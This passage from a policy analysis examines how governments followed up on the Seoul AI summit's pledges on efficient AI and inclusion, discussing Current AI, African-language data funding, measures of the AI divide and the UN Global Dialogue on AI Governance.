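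For Canada, the analysts listed the Compute Access Fund and a CAD79 million investment in a telecommunications project by Ericsson, both only loosely related to the Apulia promise about equal opportunities at work. The fund fits the Seoul pledge on access much better. Governments can offer the same programme as evidence for each declaration they sign, so a high score on the Apulia promise is weak evidence that they kept the Seoul pledge.

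### Efficient AI

The ministers had only "encouraged" companies to act on efficiency. The main international follow-up is the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France, the UN Environment Programme and ITU launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. It started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, and the support of ten governments, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Six of those governments had signed in Seoul: Chile, France, Germany, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

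The coalition had one result at its launch, a roadmap for standards on measuring AI's environmental impact, which more than 30 public and private partners had drawn up. Without common standards, companies' figures can't be compared if one counts only the electricity for training a model and another also counts daily use. But the roadmap is a plan for writing such standards, which companies would then have to adopt before it could save any energy.

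The International Energy Agency used the same summit to launch an observatory on energy and AI, which gathers data on how much power data centres and models will need and on ways of using AI to save energy. The observatory should help governments plan their electricity supply, but it puts no pressure on developers to use less power. The resilience principles from the New Delhi summit a year later are voluntary, like the other frameworks from that summit.

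South Korea has gone further on the chip part of the pledge. It plans to include Korean-made neural processing units and processing-in-memory chips in its national computing centre to stimulate demand for them, according to w.media's *South Korea’s Ministry of Science and ICT plans to launch a National AI Computing Center*. Neural processing units are specialised for AI and can use less power than GPUs. Processing-in-memory chips do some calculations where the data is stored, which saves the energy of moving it. The centre will also give Korean designers a place to test their chips. For now, though, the programme runs on Nvidia GPUs.

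### Governments had their own reasons

South Korea bought GPUs to rely less on foreign computing and to make local technology companies more competitive. In October 2026 the government announced a further project, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Given these ambitions, South Korea would probably have bought the GPUs even if it had not hosted a summit.

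South Korean industrial policy may have shaped the Seoul statement's passage on low-power chips. The country's science ministry described the passage as South Korea's own vision, so the later support for Korean chips looks more like existing policy than a response to the statement.

The French government published a voluntary framework for "frugal" AI in June 2024. It fits the ministers' wording on efficiency well, and its publication date meets the test for follow-up. But France developed it with more than 100 companies, associations, researchers and public bodies, so the work very likely began before the ministers issued their statement on 22 May.

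## Inclusion pledges: help for developing countries and the AI divide

The Seoul ministers promised developing countries less than they promised their own startups, and their firmest relevant commitment was to AI education. France, Britain and Canada have since backed projects that go somewhat further, with money for open AI tools and African-language data. But progress has been slow. Current AI, the French-led project, had only just started spending in July 2026, more than two years after the summit.

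### The Public Interest AI platform

The Paris signatories announced the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator in February 2025. It was to support "technical assistance and capacity building projects" in data, model development, computing, talent and financing, according to the passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. Under this wording, a country could in principle get help building models as well as teaching people to use them.

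Current AI, a nonprofit that started at the summit on the same day, seems to be the organisation doing this work. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists nine partner countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The Paris statement's list of the platform's founding members is the same, except that it has India instead of Switzerland. It is unclear why India, which co-chaired the summit, is missing from the later list.

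The same press release put the investment at $400 million from France, "other leading governments", foundations and companies such as Google and Salesforce. France gave €100 million, about a quarter, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). France is the only government among the seven "core partners". The other eight countries promised to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest, but the release gives no sum for any of them. Five of the eight (Chile, Germany, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland) had signed in Seoul, and joining the partnership may have cost them very little.

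Kenya and Nigeria joined as partners, which could give them some influence over which data sets and languages Current AI supports. However, the release doesn't mention board seats, votes or a share of the money for either country.

Current AI aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It had $400 million at its launch in Paris, and 17 months later Stanciuc reported that commitments had passed $400 million. So it has probably raised little new money since the launch, and it has about 16% of its target.

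Its first visible product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that Current AI and outside contributors built in seven weeks from open-source parts. It runs on Apertus, a model developed by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Current AI chose Apertus partly for its openness and range of languages, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and delete all their data with one click. A second version has followed, and AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* advertises it with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules."

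A free chatbot could be quite useful to someone like the farmer in Stanciuc's example. She lives in rural India and photographs a dying plant, but she can't look it up because she speaks no English and AI barely supports her language. But a chatbot is not capacity-building in itself. It would build capacity if, for example, a Kenyan startup used the open parts to build its own service for farmers, though that startup would still need engineers and computing power.

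Martin Tisné, Current AI's founder, argues more broadly for spending on open tools. He told Fortune (2025) that the AI market "could go either way", towards a few firms with closed models or towards wider access through open ones. If he is right, funding open tools helps poorer countries even when none of the money is spent there.

There is little sign that the Seoul statement led to any of this. The launch release doesn't mention it. President Macron said in the release that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", before he mentioned diversifying the market and fostering innovation around the world. France had good reasons of its own to pay for an alternative to American models.

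### Data for African languages

Britain and Canada have supported a project that is closer to capacity-building. In January 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub invited African researchers, startups and community organisations to apply for money to create data sets in 50 languages. The hub's backers include the British foreign ministry, Canada's International Development Research Centre, Google.org and the Gates Foundation, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

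Language models learn from text and speech, so they tend to work badly in languages with little of either online. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but none of the 34 most used on the internet is native to the continent. With a good data set, developers can adapt an existing open model to a language for much less than it costs to train a new one. The hub also pays African teams to make the data, so those teams should keep some of the skill.

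The call for proposals came after May 2024 and fits the Seoul ministers' aim of promoting linguistic diversity, so it can reasonably be counted as follow-up. A month later, in New Delhi, Britain listed an African language hub among its new AI programmes. This was probably the same hub, in which case part of the announcement was not new.

### Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria

The three African signatories have also acted on their own. Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. The Paris signatories had listed it first among the events at which they would "follow up on our commitments". The Seoul ministers had wanted developing countries to join discussions on AI governance, and Rwanda, one of those countries, was setting the agenda at this summit.

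The summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) quotes the declaration's references to AI's "transformative potential" and the "exponential pace" of its development. He finds the same sense of a new era in UN and military declarations on AI, and argues that such language serves to justify new rules and institutions. On this reading, the African governments used the common language of AI diplomacy to make their own claims.

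African governments have also been writing AI strategies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts 13 African countries with a strategy or draft policy by July 2025. They include all three African signatories of the Seoul statement and ten countries that did not sign it: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Lesotho, Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia and Zambia.

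In a rough comparison, all three African signatories have an AI strategy, against ten of the African Union's 52 other members. This gap may not be an effect of the summit, because governments that were already interested in AI were more likely to attend. The African Union published its own strategy in July 2024, two months after the summit, but the work almost certainly began before the summit because it drew on dozens of experts from across the continent.

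Laws have been slower. Nigeria's House of Representatives merged four AI bills, which passed their second reading in December 2024. Okolo and Raji criticise the main one for having no provisions on inclusive growth and no risk levels like those in the EU's AI Act. A Kenyan bill would set up a professional society and license AI and robotics work. Critics say it is too narrow and lacks effective enforcement. The Kenyan bill and the main Nigerian one date from 2023, so they can't have been a response to Seoul.

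### How wide the AI divide is

The available measures differ a good deal in what they capture.

| Measure | Figures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People with internet access | 67% worldwide, 37% in Africa, 27% in low-income countries | 2024 |
| Data-centre capacity | Less than 0.1% of the world total in low-income countries | Cited July 2026 |
| Venture capital for AI | 91% in high-income countries | Cited July 2026 |
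| AI patents | 69.7% in China, 14.2% in the United States | 2023 |

Okolo and Raji give the figures on patents and internet access, and the internet figures come from the ITU. The other two are World Bank figures that an interviewer cited in *当鸿沟不断拉大，普惠如何实现？* (2026), an article in People's Daily Overseas Edition, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. Venture capital is an incomplete measure of investment because it leaves out public money, such as India's and South Korea's spending on GPUs. Patents are a worse measure because they can reflect how much a government rewards filing them.

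Internet access is the only one of these measures that shows a visible trend, and it is improving. The 2024 figure implies that about 2.7 billion people were offline. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, put the number at 2.2 billion in July 2026. Part of the fall may be due to ITU revising its estimates. People also need more than internet access to use AI.

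Access to computing power, by contrast, seems to be growing more unequal. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that the overall gap is still growing because many low-income countries lack the money, infrastructure and people to keep up. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that the cost of training a leading model will reach $1 billion by 2027, which is more than most universities and many governments could pay.

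A gap in use can therefore narrow while a gap in computing power widens. Suppose that the share of adults using AI rises from 10% to 40% in a poor country and from 60% to 80% in a rich one. The gap falls from 50 percentage points to 40. Over the same years, the poor country's supply of advanced chips might triple from 1,000 to 3,000, while the rich country's grows from 100,000 to 500,000. The rich country would then have about 167 times as many chips as the poor one, up from 100 times.

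One reason for the difference is that the share of a country's people who use AI can't exceed 100%, so latecomers can catch up, whereas there is no such limit on how many chips a country can have. Using AI is also cheap. Someone with a phone and an internet connection can use a model that runs in another country, and open models let small firms adapt a system without paying to train one.

Countries with computing power also tend to gain more of it. Cui Shoujun of Renmin University described the cycle to the People's Daily Overseas Edition: computing power attracts talent, talent produces models, models accumulate data, data attracts capital, and the capital buys more computing power. Countries outside the cycle end up as users of the technology and suppliers of data.

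Xiao thinks open models help countries a lot in using AI, but that a country without computing power, data and trained people will still struggle to keep innovating. The Seoul pledge on education addresses only the need for trained people. Educating people in developing countries may also help rich countries, because skilled people often leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and large companies in richer countries can offer them better pay and equipment.

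### The United Nations route

Governments have also pursued capacity-building through the UN, where every country has a seat. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), "Bridging AI divides" was one of its four themes, and the others were AI's opportunities, AI safety and human rights.

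Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, six times as many as signed in Seoul. The co-chairs' summary stresses that countries need to be able to develop, shape and govern AI, not merely access it. It also records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Education is only part of that list, so the demands went well beyond the Seoul pledge.

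The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This may be partly because a UN consultation includes many governments that have no advanced AI companies to regulate. The governments' ranking also helps explain why the summits' agenda widened after Bletchley, since many of the governments the hosts wanted to attract cared more about capacity-building than safety.

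Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN's meetings in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Dunya News reported both remarks in *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

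Money is the harder part. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed a Global Fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. That is about 0.3% of this year's global investment in AI, which the People's Daily Overseas Edition puts at nearly $1 trillion. Even so, Current AI's experience is discouraging. It has rich backers and a slightly smaller target, but is still more than $2 billion short.

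China, which did not sign in Seoul, has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

### Voluntary help or obligations?

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that governments should carry out their existing commitments, backed by "financing & measurable progress" (South Centre, 2026). The Seoul inclusion pledges came with no financing and no way to measure progress.

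Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the UN should stop relying on broad principles and voluntary cooperation. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for AI companies and governments. They also question the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries, which they say obscures who profits from the spread of a risky technology and whether it works in development projects at all. If they are right, a government could keep all its Seoul pledges and still do little good.

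The case for voluntary cooperation is mostly practical. The US stayed away from the Geneva Dialogue and rejects global governance of AI outright, but in New Delhi it offered finance and experts to countries that buy American technology. An obligation to pay would probably have made it even less willing to cooperate. Voluntary projects can also start with whoever is willing, as Current AI did with nine countries.

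The drawback is that donors choose what to fund. France chose open-source tools and the US chose help for its own exports, whereas the calls in Geneva were for computing power, data, skills and institutions. Still, the South Centre's demand for measurable progress could be met without a binding treaty. Donors could keep their contributions voluntary and publish each year what they promised, what they paid and how many people they trained.
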